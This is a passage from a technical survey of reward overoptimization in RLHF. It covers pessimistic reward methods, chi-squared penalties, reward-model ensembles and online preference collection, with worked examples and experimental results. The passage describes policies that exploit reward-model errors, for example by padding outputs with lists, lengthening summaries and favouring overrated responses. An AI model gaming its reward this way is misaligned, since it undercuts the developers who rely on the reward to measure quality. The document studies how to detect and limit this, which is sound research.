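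A lower bound nearly matches this upper bound. It applies to the class of problems in which the coverage factor of the optimal policy, with v = 0, is at most Λ. If d > 6, Λ ≥ 2, n is at least of order dΛ² and Σ_D is invertible, then for some features every algorithm has a gap of at least order Λ√(d/n) on some problem in the class. Zhu and colleagues therefore call their algorithm optimal up to constant factors. But the constants include 1/γ, which appears only in the upper bound and is about 22,000 for a reward range of 10.

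The four-action bandit shows how much the choice of v matters. All but one of its comparisons are between a₁ and a₂, the two worst responses. If v is the feature vector of a₃, the coverage factors of a₁ and a₂ grow like √n while f shrinks like 1/√n, so their penalties don't shrink as data accumulates. With C = 1 and δ = 0.05, these penalties are about 23, far more than the learned rewards of up to 1.46. The coverage factor of a₄ stays near 1, so its penalty shrinks with f. The algorithm picks a₃, which is only 0.1 worse than the optimal a₄, until f drops below 0.1 at about 54,000 comparisons, and then picks a₄.

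As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest setting v to the most common feature vector in the data. In their bandit, that is the vector for a₂, which appears in every comparison. The penalties then fall on a₃ and a₄, whose advantage over a₂ depends on a single label, and the algorithm picks a₁ or a₂ at every n. This is consistent with the theorem because the coverage factor of a₄ relative to a₂ is about √n, so the bound does not shrink as n grows. Pessimism keeps the policy near the baseline, so the baseline has to be acceptable.

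The width f is also very conservative. In the three-response example with C = 1 and δ = 0.05, f reaches 0.5 only after about 1,800 comparisons. About 70 of these would include response C, and by then maximum likelihood would be unlikely to still overrate it by 2.5. After 100 comparisons, f is 2.1. With response A as the baseline, the lower bound for B is then −2.1, so the algorithm always chooses A, whose true reward of 0 is below the reference policy's 0.36.

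### Penalizing the policy's average or each response

Xiong and colleagues add the KL penalty to this approach and call the method offline Gibbs sampling from human feedback (GSHF). They analyze two versions of it, including the KL term in the gap for both.

One version subtracts f·‖m − v‖ from the penalized objective, where m is again the policy's average feature vector, so it is pessimistic maximum likelihood with a KL penalty. Its gap is at most 2f·‖m − v‖, with m now taken from the comparison policy. The other version subtracts f·‖φ(x, y) − v‖ from the reward of each response and returns the Gibbs policy of the result. Its gap is at most

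2f·E_π‖φ(x, y) − v‖ − β·KL(π‖π̂).

By Jensen's inequality, the norm of an average is at most the average of the norms, so penalizing the average gives the smaller uncertainty term. If v is the reference policy's average feature vector, the reference policy's penalty is zero. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's objective value is at least as high as the reference policy's, however poor the coverage. In the three-response example after 100 comparisons, this version returns the reference policy. The per-response version lacks this guarantee because, with the same v, the reference policy's penalty averages 0.79f.

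The per-response version is easier to use because its penalty is part of the reward, so developers can run PPO on the corrected reward without further changes. A penalty on the average depends on the whole policy and does not split into scores for single responses. Both versions need a feature map and an inverse covariance matrix, and the matrix has no exact counterpart when developers train the whole reward model.

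When each response has its own parameter, the penalty on the average has a simple form. Suppose that labelers compare pairs sampled from π_ref, that v is the reference average, and that Σ_D equals its expected value. The penalty is then

f·√(χ²(π‖π_ref)/2), where χ²(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y (π(y) − π_ref(y))²/π_ref(y).

The uncertainty about a policy thus grows with its chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. KL divergence is a poor substitute for this measure. If a policy raises the probability of one response from one in a million to 10%, its KL divergence is only about 1.1 nats, but its chi-squared divergence is about 10,000.

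### An adversarial reward that becomes a fine-tuning loss

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, replace the confidence set with a game. Let L(r) be the average negative log-likelihood of the comparisons under a reward r, and let π_base be a baseline policy. Their algorithm solves

max_π min_r { α·(E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)) + L(r) }.

For each policy, the inner minimum selects a reward function under which the policy gains little over the baseline, while L(r) penalizes functions that fit the comparisons badly. The weight α controls the tradeoff between fit and pessimism. This formulation works for any class of reward functions, but solving it directly is intractable for a language model.

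Suppose that swapping the maximum and the minimum changes nothing. The best policy for a fixed r is then its Gibbs policy π_r, and the best value of E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) is β log Z. Since r = β log(π_r/π_ref) + β log Z, subtracting E_base[r] cancels β log Z and leaves −β·E_base[log π_r] plus a constant. Substituting the same expression for r into L gives the DPO loss. The whole problem becomes

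min_π { −αβ·E_base[log π(y | x)] + DPO loss }.

The added term is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on responses from π_base. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, π_base is the distribution of preferred responses in the dataset. They call the method regularized preference optimization (RPO). The term prevents the DPO failure described earlier, in which the policy puts most of its probability on a response outside the data.

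The guarantee for the game is for the gap without the KL term. It assumes realizability, rewards between 0 and R, and comparisons that cover the comparison policy relative to π_base, with coefficient C. With β = 1/√n and a suitable α, the gap for R = 1 is at most

(8.5·(C² + 1)·√(log(N/δ)) + KL(π‖π_ref)) / √n,

where N is the covering number of the reward class. If C = 1 and log(N/δ) is 4,096, bringing this below 0.1 takes about 117 million comparisons. The KL penalty accounts for little of that. A comparison policy 10 nats from π_ref adds 10 to a numerator of about 1,080.

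Liu and colleagues trained two series of models with about 7 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, RPO beat DPO in 56% of comparisons for one series and 54% for the other. Each figure comes from 150 examples, so its standard error is about 4 percentage points, and neither result clearly differs from a tie. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 questions, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 21.2% to 23.3% for one series and from 15.4% to 15.5% for the other.

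Swapping the maximum and the minimum requires a convex or nearly convex reward class. Linear rewards satisfy this, but neural networks of a fixed architecture generally do not. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2025) shows that the condition matters. In its example, the reference policy gives response S with probability 1/2, rare responses U and V with probability 1/(2n) each, and a worthless response otherwise. S has a reward of 1/2, and either U or V has a reward of 1 while the other has 0. The reward class contains only these two possibilities.

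For large n there is a 13.5% chance that none of the n comparisons includes U or V. Both candidate rewards then fit equally well, and maximum likelihood may return the wrong one. With n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, the resulting Gibbs policy gives the bad rare response 96% of the time and loses 0.48 relative to always giving S. The fine-tuning loss does not help, because it is the same for both candidates when π_base is the reference policy. The original game would lead to S, since a policy that favors U or V has a low reward under one of the candidates. The swapped version would also avoid the failure if the class included the average of the two candidates, under which neither U nor V has a higher reward than S.

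In a two-prompt variant of this example, DPO with the fine-tuning loss does poorly for every β. If β is at most 1/(2 log n), it falls short of S by a constant amount with constant probability. If β is larger, the shortfall is at least of order 1/log n, and halving this bound requires squaring the number of comparisons. However, the proof breaks ties between equally good candidates in the least favorable way.

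### Replacing KL with a chi-squared penalty

Huang and colleagues argue that KL regularization is too weak to prevent overoptimization and propose a stronger penalty, β·(χ²(π‖π_ref)/2 + KL(π‖π_ref)). Its optimum satisfies

r(x, y) = β·(ρ + log ρ) + a term that depends only on x, where ρ = π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x).

A high reward raises a response's probability roughly linearly here, rather than exponentially as it does with KL alone, where the right-hand side has only log ρ. For rewards between 0 and R_max, the density ratio ρ is at most of order 1 + R_max/β, compared with exp(R_max/β) for a Gibbs policy. At R_max = 1 and β = 0.02, these bounds are 51 and about 5 × 10²¹.

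The algorithm, χ²-preference optimization (χPO), is DPO with log ρ replaced by ρ + log ρ and the resulting reward differences clipped to [−2R_max, 2R_max]. It needs no reward model, confidence set or covariance matrix. The substitution is valid because the KL term keeps every response's probability above zero. Any positive weight on the KL term gives the same guarantee.

The chi-squared part takes over the role of the lower confidence bound. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the learned reward differences on pairs from π_ref. As in the reward-shift term of Tang and colleagues, the average error under a policy π is at most ε√C_π, where C_π = 1 + χ²(π‖π_ref). For any C_π,

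ε√C_π ≤ βC_π/2 + ε²/(2β).

The penalty on the learned policy therefore offsets any overestimate of its reward by the reward model, except for ε²/(2β) and a constant of order β. The same step fails for a KL penalty because C_π can be exponentially larger than the KL divergence.

The resulting bound on the gap without the KL term is, up to constants,

ε√C_π + βC_π + ε²/β,

where C_π now belongs to the comparison policy and ε² is of order V²·e^(4R_max)·log(|Π|/δ)/n. Here |Π| is the number of candidate policies and V limits the range of their implicit rewards. With the best β, the gap is of order ε√C_π. That β depends on C_π, and setting β in proportion to ε instead gives a gap of order ε·C_π for all comparison policies at once. The theorem assumes that the policy class contains the exact optimum of the new penalized objective.

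In the example with S, U and V, with the wrong candidate reward, n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, the new penalty keeps the probability of the bad response at 0.5%, and the policy loses 0.003 relative to always giving S. With the KL penalty alone, the best β is about 0.145, and the policy loses 0.03.

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on summarizing Reddit posts, using a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and GPT-4o as the judge.

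| β | Passes over the data | Win rate, χPO | Win rate, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

DPO collapses at the small β, while χPO does not. At their best settings, the two methods are within one standard error of each other. The same β is also a stronger penalty in χPO, whose policies stayed much closer to the reference policy. The experiment shows that χPO is less sensitive to a badly chosen β or to long training, which is useful when developers cannot reliably detect overoptimization. It does not show that χPO produces better summaries than a well-tuned DPO.

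### Why KL can be both too weak and sufficient

Zhao, Ji and colleagues proved that a KL penalty with a pessimistic reward needs only single-policy coverage and reaches the fast 1/ε rate. The apparent conflict with the results above comes from a difference in algorithms. Theirs subtracts an explicit uncertainty estimate from the reward before applying the KL penalty. Huang and colleagues prove that the KL penalty fails when it is the only source of pessimism, with either a plain maximum likelihood estimate or the fine-tuning loss.

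The example with S, U and V is consistent with both. When the data cannot distinguish the two candidate rewards, the pessimistic reward is the lower of the two, which is 1/2 for S and 0 for everything else. The Gibbs policy for this reward at β = 0.05 loses 0.00002 relative to always giving S, which is less than χPO loses.

Zhao, Ji and colleagues also measure success differently from Huang and colleagues. They hold β fixed and measure the gap between the learned policy and the Gibbs policy for the true reward, including the KL term. Huang and colleagues leave the KL term out, so β has to shrink as n grows. At a fixed β, any harm from the plain estimate in Huang and colleagues' example vanishes as n grows, because the reference probabilities of U and V go to zero and the Gibbs policy can raise them by a factor of at most e^(1/β).

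*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* gives an earlier guarantee for KL without pessimism, which also contains the factor exp(1/β). At β = 1/(2 log n) this factor is n², so the bound is useless in the range where Huang and colleagues prove a constant loss. The plain estimate is adequate when β is large compared with 1/log n. For a million comparisons, 1/log n is 0.07, well above the values of β preferred for InstructGPT. Pessimism, or a penalty that supplies it, therefore matters at the values of β that developers use.

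### A chi-squared bound from correlation

The guarantees so far assume realizability, which makes the reward error shrink as data accumulate. *Correlated Proxies* gives a chi-squared bound without this assumption. It requires only that the learned and true rewards have a correlation c > 0 over responses from the reference policy.

Shift and scale both rewards so that they have mean 0 and variance 1 under π_ref. Then r̂ = c·r* + √(1 − c²)·z, where z also has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with r*. By Cauchy–Schwarz, no policy can have an average z above √χ²(π‖π_ref). Solving for the true reward gives

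E_π[r*] ≥ (E_π[r̂] − √((1 − c²)·χ²(π‖π_ref))) / c.

If the right-hand side is positive for a policy, that policy is better than the reference policy, whatever form the errors take. Maximizing the right-hand side means optimizing the learned reward with a penalty on the square root of the chi-squared divergence.

In the three-response example, the correlation is 0.77. At β = 0.5 the bound guarantees that the true reward rises by at least 0.21 over the reference policy, in the original units, and the actual increase is 0.27. At β = 0.05 the bound allows a fall of up to 1.58, and the actual fall is 1.36. Writing r* in terms of r̂ instead gives the exact worst case over all true rewards with the given correlation,

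c·g − √((1 − c²)·(χ²(π‖π_ref) − g²)), with g = E_π[r̂].

Part of the divergence is needed to raise the learned reward, and the term g² removes that part. With only three responses, the errors have one remaining direction, so this formula reproduces the actual changes of 0.27 and −1.36.

The bound is much tighter than the confidence bounds because it assumes c is known. Developers have to estimate c, and preference labels reveal the true reward only indirectly. A correlation measured over common responses is also weak evidence about rare ones, and the bound accounts for this only through the χ² divergence, which is very large for policies that favor rare responses. At a χ² divergence of 10,000, even a correlation of 0.99 allows an error of 14 standard deviations in the learned reward.

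### Training on a pessimistic reward without a KL penalty

If the learned reward is already pessimistic, the theory does not require the extra caution of a KL penalty. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tests this with PET, which fine-tunes an ordinary reward model to lower the score of its own best-of-N policy relative to the reference policy, while still fitting the comparisons. No other way of choosing among the same N samples gives a higher expected learned reward, so best-of-N sampling solves the inner maximization of the game without a Gibbs policy or a KL term.

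The guarantee is nearly the same as that of Liu and colleagues, but without the term KL(π‖π_ref)/√n. It compares the best-of-N policy for the PET reward with any other best-of-N policy that the data cover. The theorem has no convexity condition, although the objective takes a maximum over policies and then minimizes the result over rewards. Some such condition seems necessary. If the example with S, U and V also includes a third candidate reward that ranks S highest but fits the comparisons worse, the first two candidates remain tied. With N well above n, best-of-N then usually picks the bad rare response, even though a best-of-N policy that the data cover well would pick S.

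Xu and colleagues then trained 1-billion-parameter Pythia models with PPO to summarize Reddit posts. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model compared the results with human summaries.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL from π_ref (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| PET | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| PET | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a penalty, the ordinary reward model led to a policy far worse than the supervised model, which won 25.6% of the time. With the PET reward, the unpenalized policy reached a divergence of 114 nats and still did better than the penalized one. A large divergence therefore does not by itself show exploitation. If a policy always gives the same summary, its divergence is minus the log of that summary's reference probability, which can be tens of nats even for an unremarkable summary.

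The theorem does not explain this result, because it covers best-of-N policies. With the N = 64 that PET used in these runs, such a policy is at most about 3.2 nats from the policy it samples from. PPO went to 114 nats, where the proof does not rule out errors in the PET reward. The practical gain was small. The best policy with the PET reward won 40.8% of the time and the ordinary method with its KL penalty won 40.2%, a difference too small to rank the two. In direct comparisons, the PET policy won 57.2% of the time against the ordinary method but only 50.1% against DPO.

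The advantage was clearer on a second task, continuing movie reviews with positive sentiment. The unpenalized PET policy scored 98.3, compared with 95.0 for DPO and 91.8 for PPO trained on the ordinary reward with a KL penalty. The same model labeled the comparisons and scored the final policies, so the reward error came mainly from limited data, which is the kind of error pessimism is designed to handle.

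## Reward-model ensembles

The confidence widths in the previous section rely on a covariance matrix that has no exact counterpart for a fully trained neural reward model. Developers instead train several reward models on the same comparisons and treat their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty.

Each member of a reward-model ensemble is one of many reward functions that fit the data. The members usually differ only in their random seed, and their training does not search for the most pessimistic reward function that still fits. Their scores can therefore span a much narrower range than a confidence interval would.

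### Combining the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three ways to combine the scores r₁, …, r_k of k models for one response:

- mean: r̄ = (1/k) Σᵢ rᵢ;
- worst case: minᵢ rᵢ;
- variance-penalized: r̄ − λ·(1/k) Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)², where the developer chooses λ.

Suppose five models give a response scores of 2.0, 1.9, 1.8, 1.6 and 0.2. The mean is 1.5 and the worst case is 0.2. The variance is 0.44, so the penalized score at λ = 0.5 is 1.5 − 0.5 × 0.44 = 1.28. If all five models give another response 1.3, the first response ranks higher by the mean, but the second ranks higher by both the worst case and the penalized score.

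Combining the scores this way requires a common zero, which preference comparisons do not provide. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal et al., 2023) points out that each model may shift all its rewards for a prompt by its own constant, which makes the minimum and the median meaningless. The model that gave 0.2 might score every response to this prompt about 1.6 lower than the others do, in which case it would not disagree with them at all. The paper adds a small training penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each comparison, which pulls every model's rewards toward zero.

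Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. They treat the reward of a response as a probability distribution p, which for an ensemble gives each member's score a probability of 1/k. An adversary may replace p by any other distribution q at a cost of β·KL(q‖p). The lowest value of the expected reward plus this cost is

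−β log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

The algebra is the same as for the Gibbs policy, with the sign of the reward reversed. The formula tends to the mean as β grows and to the worst case as β goes to zero. If p is a normal distribution with variance s², it equals the mean minus s²/(2β), which is the variance-penalized rule with λ = 1/(2β). For the five scores above, the exact formula and the normal approximation give:

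| β | Exact formula | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| 1 | 1.22 | 1.28 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | −0.70 |
| 0.02 | 0.23 | −9.50 |

Below β ≈ 0.17, the approximation is lower than every member's score, which no distribution over the members can justify. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it as the default, because a small ensemble provides little information about the shape of p beyond its mean and variance. With five members, even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%.

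Hahami and colleagues' formula for λ is hard to use in practice. Coste and colleagues ran PPO with a KL coefficient of 0.01, for which the formula gives λ = 50, but they used λ = 0.1. Hahami and colleagues give the adversary the same β as the policy only for simplicity. If the two values can differ, developers still have to tune λ.

The formula is cautious because of the adversary, not because of uncertainty alone. A developer maximizing the average of the penalized objective over p would use the plain mean, because the objective is linear in the reward. A Bayesian derivation in the same paper even raises the scores of uncertain responses, to 1.66 in the example at β = 1.

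### When the combined score is a lower bound

A pessimistic reward limits exploitation if it does not exceed the true reward at any response the policy might move to. The worst-case rule satisfies this condition when, for each such response, at least one ensemble member does not overrate it. The variance-penalized rule satisfies it when the members' average overestimate is at most λ times the variance. The mean subtracts no penalty, so it satisfies the condition only when the members' average error is zero or negative.

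An error that all members share violates all these conditions. In the three-response example, suppose five models score A and B correctly but give the false answer C scores of 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6 and 1.7. C's mean score is 1.5, its penalized score at λ = 0.5 is 1.49, and its worst-case score is 1.3. All three rules therefore rank C above B, whose score is 1, even though C's true reward is −1. At β = 0.05, the Gibbs policy for the worst-case reward chooses C 96% of the time and has a true reward of −0.91, hardly better than the −1.00 of the policy trained on a single model.

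Ensemble members can make the same error because they are trained on the same dataset. In the four-action bandit of Zhu and colleagues, a single misleading label makes the two worst responses look best. The likelihood has only one maximum, so models trained from any seed converge to the same wrong reward and do not disagree, even though the confidence set is wide. Training each member on its own random resample of the comparisons would help, because about 37% of resamples would omit that label. Members trained without it would have no data on the corresponding reward difference and could disagree about it.

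### Shared and independent error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out which part of the error averaging removes. In the simplest case, member i's score is the true reward plus c + uᵢ, where c is an error common to all members and uᵢ is that member's own. If these errors are independent and have mean zero over the candidate responses, then

variance of the average's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/k,

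expected variance among the members = ((k − 1)/k)·Var(u).

Adding members shrinks only the second term of the first line. If Var(c) and Var(u) are both 0.5, the average's error variance is 1 with one model, 0.6 with five and 0.505 with a hundred. Disagreement, in the second line, depends only on u, so it can be high when the average is reliable and low when the average is bad.

The same formula gives an effective ensemble size of k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between two members' errors. For a panel of four models, Afrin and Shihab estimated an effective size of about 1.5. This implies a correlation of about 0.56, which would limit the effective size to at most 1.8, however many models were added. But they measured the errors against another reward model, whose own errors are indistinguishable from errors shared by the whole panel, so the true correlation may be lower.

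The members' scores alone cannot reveal the shared error c, because adding any amount to a response's true reward and subtracting it from c leaves every score unchanged. For example, scores of 1.3 to 1.7 for response C are equally consistent with a true reward of 1.5 and one of −1. Distinguishing the two requires evidence about the response's quality from outside the ensemble.

In best-of-N sampling, if the error in the ensemble's average reward is sub-Gaussian with variance parameter v, the average overstates the reward of the selected response by at most √(2v log N) in expectation, apart from a constant for the prompt. The selected response's expected reward falls short of the best candidate's by at most twice that. The first bound is close to the earlier limit of σ√(2K) on the excess at a KL budget K, because the KL divergence of best-of-N sampling is at most log N − (N − 1)/N. With N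 = 64, normal errors and the variances above, the first bound is 2.9 for one model and 2.2 for five, and it approaches 2.0 as more models are added. If the errors were fully independent, the bound for five models would be 1.3.

The bound also holds when the search adapts to earlier scores, provided that the errors of new candidates, conditional on everything seen so far, are still sub-Gaussian with the same v. Reinforcement learning may violate this condition because it moves the policy toward responses that the ensemble members overrate.

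Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a similar result for the Gibbs policy, assuming that the ensemble members are independent draws from a distribution of training runs. As the number of members k grows, the true reward of the policy trained on their average approaches that of a policy trained on the expected member, with a difference of order 1/√k. Any bias in the expected member remains. The rate's constant is the same as in their earlier bound, where it was up to about 220,000 in the example at β = 0.1. If the true reward and the members' deviations each have a standard deviation of 0.1 under the reference policy, this worst-case bound falls below 0.1 only with nearly 500 million members.

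### Early experiments with random seeds

Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the true reward and had it label all the comparisons. The learned reward models had between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The five members of each ensemble differed only in the fine-tuning seed, which set the initial weights of the last layer and the order of the data. In one version of the dataset, they made 25% of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement among people.

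With best-of-N sampling up to N = 12,500, ensembles raised the final true reward by up to about 30% over the average single model when the labels were clean, and by up to about 75% when they were noisy. With noisy labels, averaging the members' rewards still led to overoptimization, while the worst-case and variance-penalized rules did not. In PPO without a KL penalty, these two rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 eliminated it without notably lowering the true reward. A single reward model needed β = 0.2, which lowered performance considerably. Ensembles of four or five models gave most of the benefit.

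All members were trained on the same wrong labels, so the gains suggest that small reward models overfit noise in ways that depend on the seed. With noisy labels, PPO on the mean reward raised the variance among members about 2.5 times, while PPO with the variance penalty raised it by only about 20%.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and also varied the pretraining of the reward models. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each copy five times. On held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, the 25 largest models were almost equally accurate, at 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But given 64 candidate summaries, two models with the same pretraining seed ranked the same summary highest 43% of the time, and two with different pretraining seeds did so only 26% of the time.

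Best-of-64 selection raised the average score by 2.21 when measured by the reward model that made the selection, by 1.96 when measured by models with the same pretraining seed, and by 1.68 when measured by models with a different one. Varying only the fine-tuning seed therefore reveals less than half as much overstatement as varying the pretraining seed, and neither reveals errors common to all the models.

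The effect on the selected summaries was smaller but consistent. According to a larger T5 reward model, summaries selected using a single reward model beat the supervised policy's summaries 85.3% of the time on average.

| Members differ in | Mean | Mean minus standard deviation | Median | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning seed | 87.3% | 87.2% | 86.7% | 86.8% |
| Pretraining seed | 90.0% | 89.5% | 88.9% | 88.3% |

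The source of the ensemble's diversity mattered more than the rule for combining rewards, and the mean was the best rule here. PPO optimized more strongly against the reward models. With models of 770 million parameters, lowering β from 0.03 to 0.01 reduced the judge's reward from 1.51 to 1.43 for single models and from 1.66 to 1.56 for the mean over fine-tuning seeds. For the mean over pretraining seeds, it raised the reward from 1.85 to 2.04. With models of 220 million parameters, the reward fell in all three cases.

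Some exploits worked on every kind of ensemble. In the preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses contained lists. After PPO against an ensemble with different pretraining seeds, about 50% of responses did, and the share was the same after PPO against three of its five members individually. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but that the policy moves far from the data, where all members extrapolate in the same wrong way. Their judge may share some of these errors because it was trained on the same data. A prompted PaLM 2 model, which had not seen those data, detected more exploitation.

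Pretraining several language models takes a lot of compute, so much of the later work has focused on ensembles that need less. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that three linear output layers on one shared network led to about the same true reward as three separate reward models. This fits the finding that separate fine-tuning adds little diversity.

Even models from different developers can share exploitable errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward for solving grade-school math problems was the average judgment of four language models from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Accuracy improved at first, then fell with longer training while the average judgment kept rising.

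### Whether disagreement tracks error

Disagreement among ensemble members has tracked error only weakly where researchers have measured it directly. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained one reward model on a full set of about 93,000 human comparisons, then used its labels to train ensembles on a subset. This let them compute each ensemble's exact error on every pair of summaries. The rank correlation between this error and the variance among members was at most 0.36, even though the members were trained on different resamples of the data. Using disagreement to choose which pairs to label worked no better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model.

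*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four methods of estimating reward uncertainty on newer models: ensembles of small networks on top of a frozen language model, ensembles of low-rank adapters (small trainable additions to a model's weights), random dropout in a DPO policy, and a Bayesian linear output layer. The linear layer's uncertainty equals, up to a constant, the confidence width from the linear theory, with the language model's internal representation of the response as the feature vector. This estimate is trustworthy only if the true reward is linear in that representation.

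The linear layer did best in most, but not all, settings. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method, and models already fine-tuned as reward models were much better starting points for methods that keep the language model frozen. For the two models examined in detail, predicted preference probabilities were off by less than 0.1 on average and the confidence bounds by less than 0.01. The second figure doesn't show that the bounds are tight, because it measures only how far the true frequency lies outside them, and very wide bounds would score zero. All tests also used responses from existing benchmarks, not from a policy optimized against the reward model, which is where the bounds would have to hold.

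A variance estimate may still make training more predictable. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, multiply the KL penalty for each response by the variance s² of its reward. The resulting optimum is

π = π_ref·exp((r̂ − μ)/(βs²) − 1),

where μ makes the probabilities sum to one. (The paper leaves out μ, which does not cancel when s² differs between responses.) For a version with a quadratic constraint in place of the KL term, they prove that weighting by variance makes the policy less likely to end up worse than the reference policy. They trained GPT-2 80 times with each method, using ten reward models. With the weighting, 5% of the policies did worse than the reference policy, compared with 29% without it, while the difference in average reward was not significant. The weighting also changes the overall strength of the penalty, so the comparison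 does not isolate the value of knowing which rewards are uncertain.

The proof assumes that reward errors are independent across responses and average to zero, which rules out a shared bias. If there is such a bias, the weighting can do harm. The five scores for C have a variance of only 0.02, so the penalty for moving probability to C would be one fiftieth of the penalty for a response with a variance of 1.

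Afrin and Shihab tested whether disagreement among reward models helps select better answers. They used five reward models to choose among 32 attempts at each of 120 math problems. The attempts came from a weak language model, and most were wrong. Selecting by mean score found a correct answer 10.0% of the time, and an uncertainty-penalized rule did so 10.8% of the time, a difference well within the margin of error. Averaging the five models' scores did beat the average single model, by 2.8 percentage points.

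They also derive a bound on the selection error that developers could compute from two outside measures of quality whose errors are unrelated. For the math problems, these measures were exact answer checking and a separate reward model. With 80 pairs of answers, the bound was no better than the largest error the scoring scale allows. They estimate that a useful bound would take about 100,000 pairs.

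## Collecting new comparisons while the policy trains

An error shared by all members of an ensemble goes undetected until someone labels a response that reveals it. Online collection can produce such labels.

These labels are directly relevant to exploitation because a policy's excess is the average error in the reward difference between one of its responses and one from the reference policy. Comparisons of such pairs therefore measure the excess. In the three-response example at β = 0.05, the policy gives the overrated response C 99.9% of the time. If each pair has one response from this policy and one from the reference policy, about 98 of 100 pairs compare C with A or B, and C loses most of them. If both responses come from the current policy, there is only about a 16% chance that any of the 100 pairs compares C with another response.

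Good responses that the policy rarely gives are harder to find. Suppose the reference policy gives an excellent response once in a million samples. The true reward is 1 for this response and 0 for all others, and the learned reward is 0 throughout. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy would give the excellent response 99.8% of the time. But the learned policy is still the reference policy, so people see the excellent response only after 500,000 pairs on average. Until then, the suboptimality gap with the KL term is 0.31, although the excess is zero.

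Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that this can happen to online DPO, which refits the policy to all comparisons so far and draws both new responses from it. For any β below 0.087, they construct a problem with two responses in which, with constant probability, the gap stays above 1/8 for ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds of one comparison each. That is about 260 rounds at β = 0.02 and 134,000 at β = 0.01.

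### One policy to exploit and one to explore

The online algorithm of Xiong and colleagues uses two policies with different jobs. It assumes a linear reward and works in rounds, each with a batch of m comparisons:

1. Fit the learned reward to all comparisons so far by maximum likelihood. The main policy π₁ is its Gibbs policy, with no bonus or penalty for uncertainty.
2. For any other policy π, compute the uncertainty U(π) = b·‖φ(π) − φ(π₁)‖, where φ(π) is the policy's average feature vector, the norm uses the inverse data covariance, and b is the width of the confidence bound. Choose the second policy π₂ to maximize U(π) among policies with β·KL(π‖π₁) ≤ U(π).
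3. For each of m prompts, sample one response from π₁ and one from π₂. Labelers compare them, and the batch joins the data.

At the end, developers pick the main policy that does best on a validation set. Since π₂ is never the final product, it can give bad responses as long as they are informative.

The limit on π₂ comes from the decomposition of the suboptimality gap in the section on pessimism. With the optimal policy π* as the comparison policy, the gap is the error in the reward difference between π* and π₁, minus β·KL(π*‖π₁). The gap cannot be negative, and the error is at most U(π*) with high probability. So β·KL(π*‖π₁) ≤ U(π*), and π* satisfies the limit. The gap of π₁ is at most U(π*), which is at most U(π₂) because π₂ maximizes U within the limit.

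Each batch compares responses along the most uncertain direction in feature space, so the uncertainty cannot stay large for many rounds. With m = d/(γ²ε²) comparisons per batch, where d is the number of features and γ is the exponential factor from the sigmoid, about d log d rounds are enough for one of the main policies to be within ε of optimal on the KL-regularized objective. This takes on the order of d²/(γ²ε²) comparisons in total, up to logarithmic factors, and requires no offline data.

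For d = 4,096, the theorem requires about 44,000 rounds, which would take more than 800 years at the usual pace of one a week. At ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.2, each round would need about 10 million comparisons.

Xiong and colleagues also analyze a simpler version in which π₂ is a fixed reference policy. Its guarantee requires offline data that cover the difference between π* and this reference policy. Online comparisons still help because they come from policies that approach π*, so they cover that difference better than the offline data do.

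Their main language-model experiment used this simpler version. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Open-LLaMA model at β = 0.1, with DPO in place of an exact Gibbs policy. A 13-billion-parameter reward model served as the true reward and labeled all the comparisons. The offline methods had 77,000 comparisons. The hybrid method started with 25,000 and collected the other 52,000 over three rounds.

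| Method | New labels during training | True reward, familiar prompts | True reward, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | No | 0.27 | −0.21 |
| DPO | No | 2.15 | 1.71 |
| Rejection sampling + DPO | No | 2.25 | 1.89 |
| The same in several steps | No | 2.59 | 2.41 |
| Hybrid | Yes | 2.67 | 2.46 |

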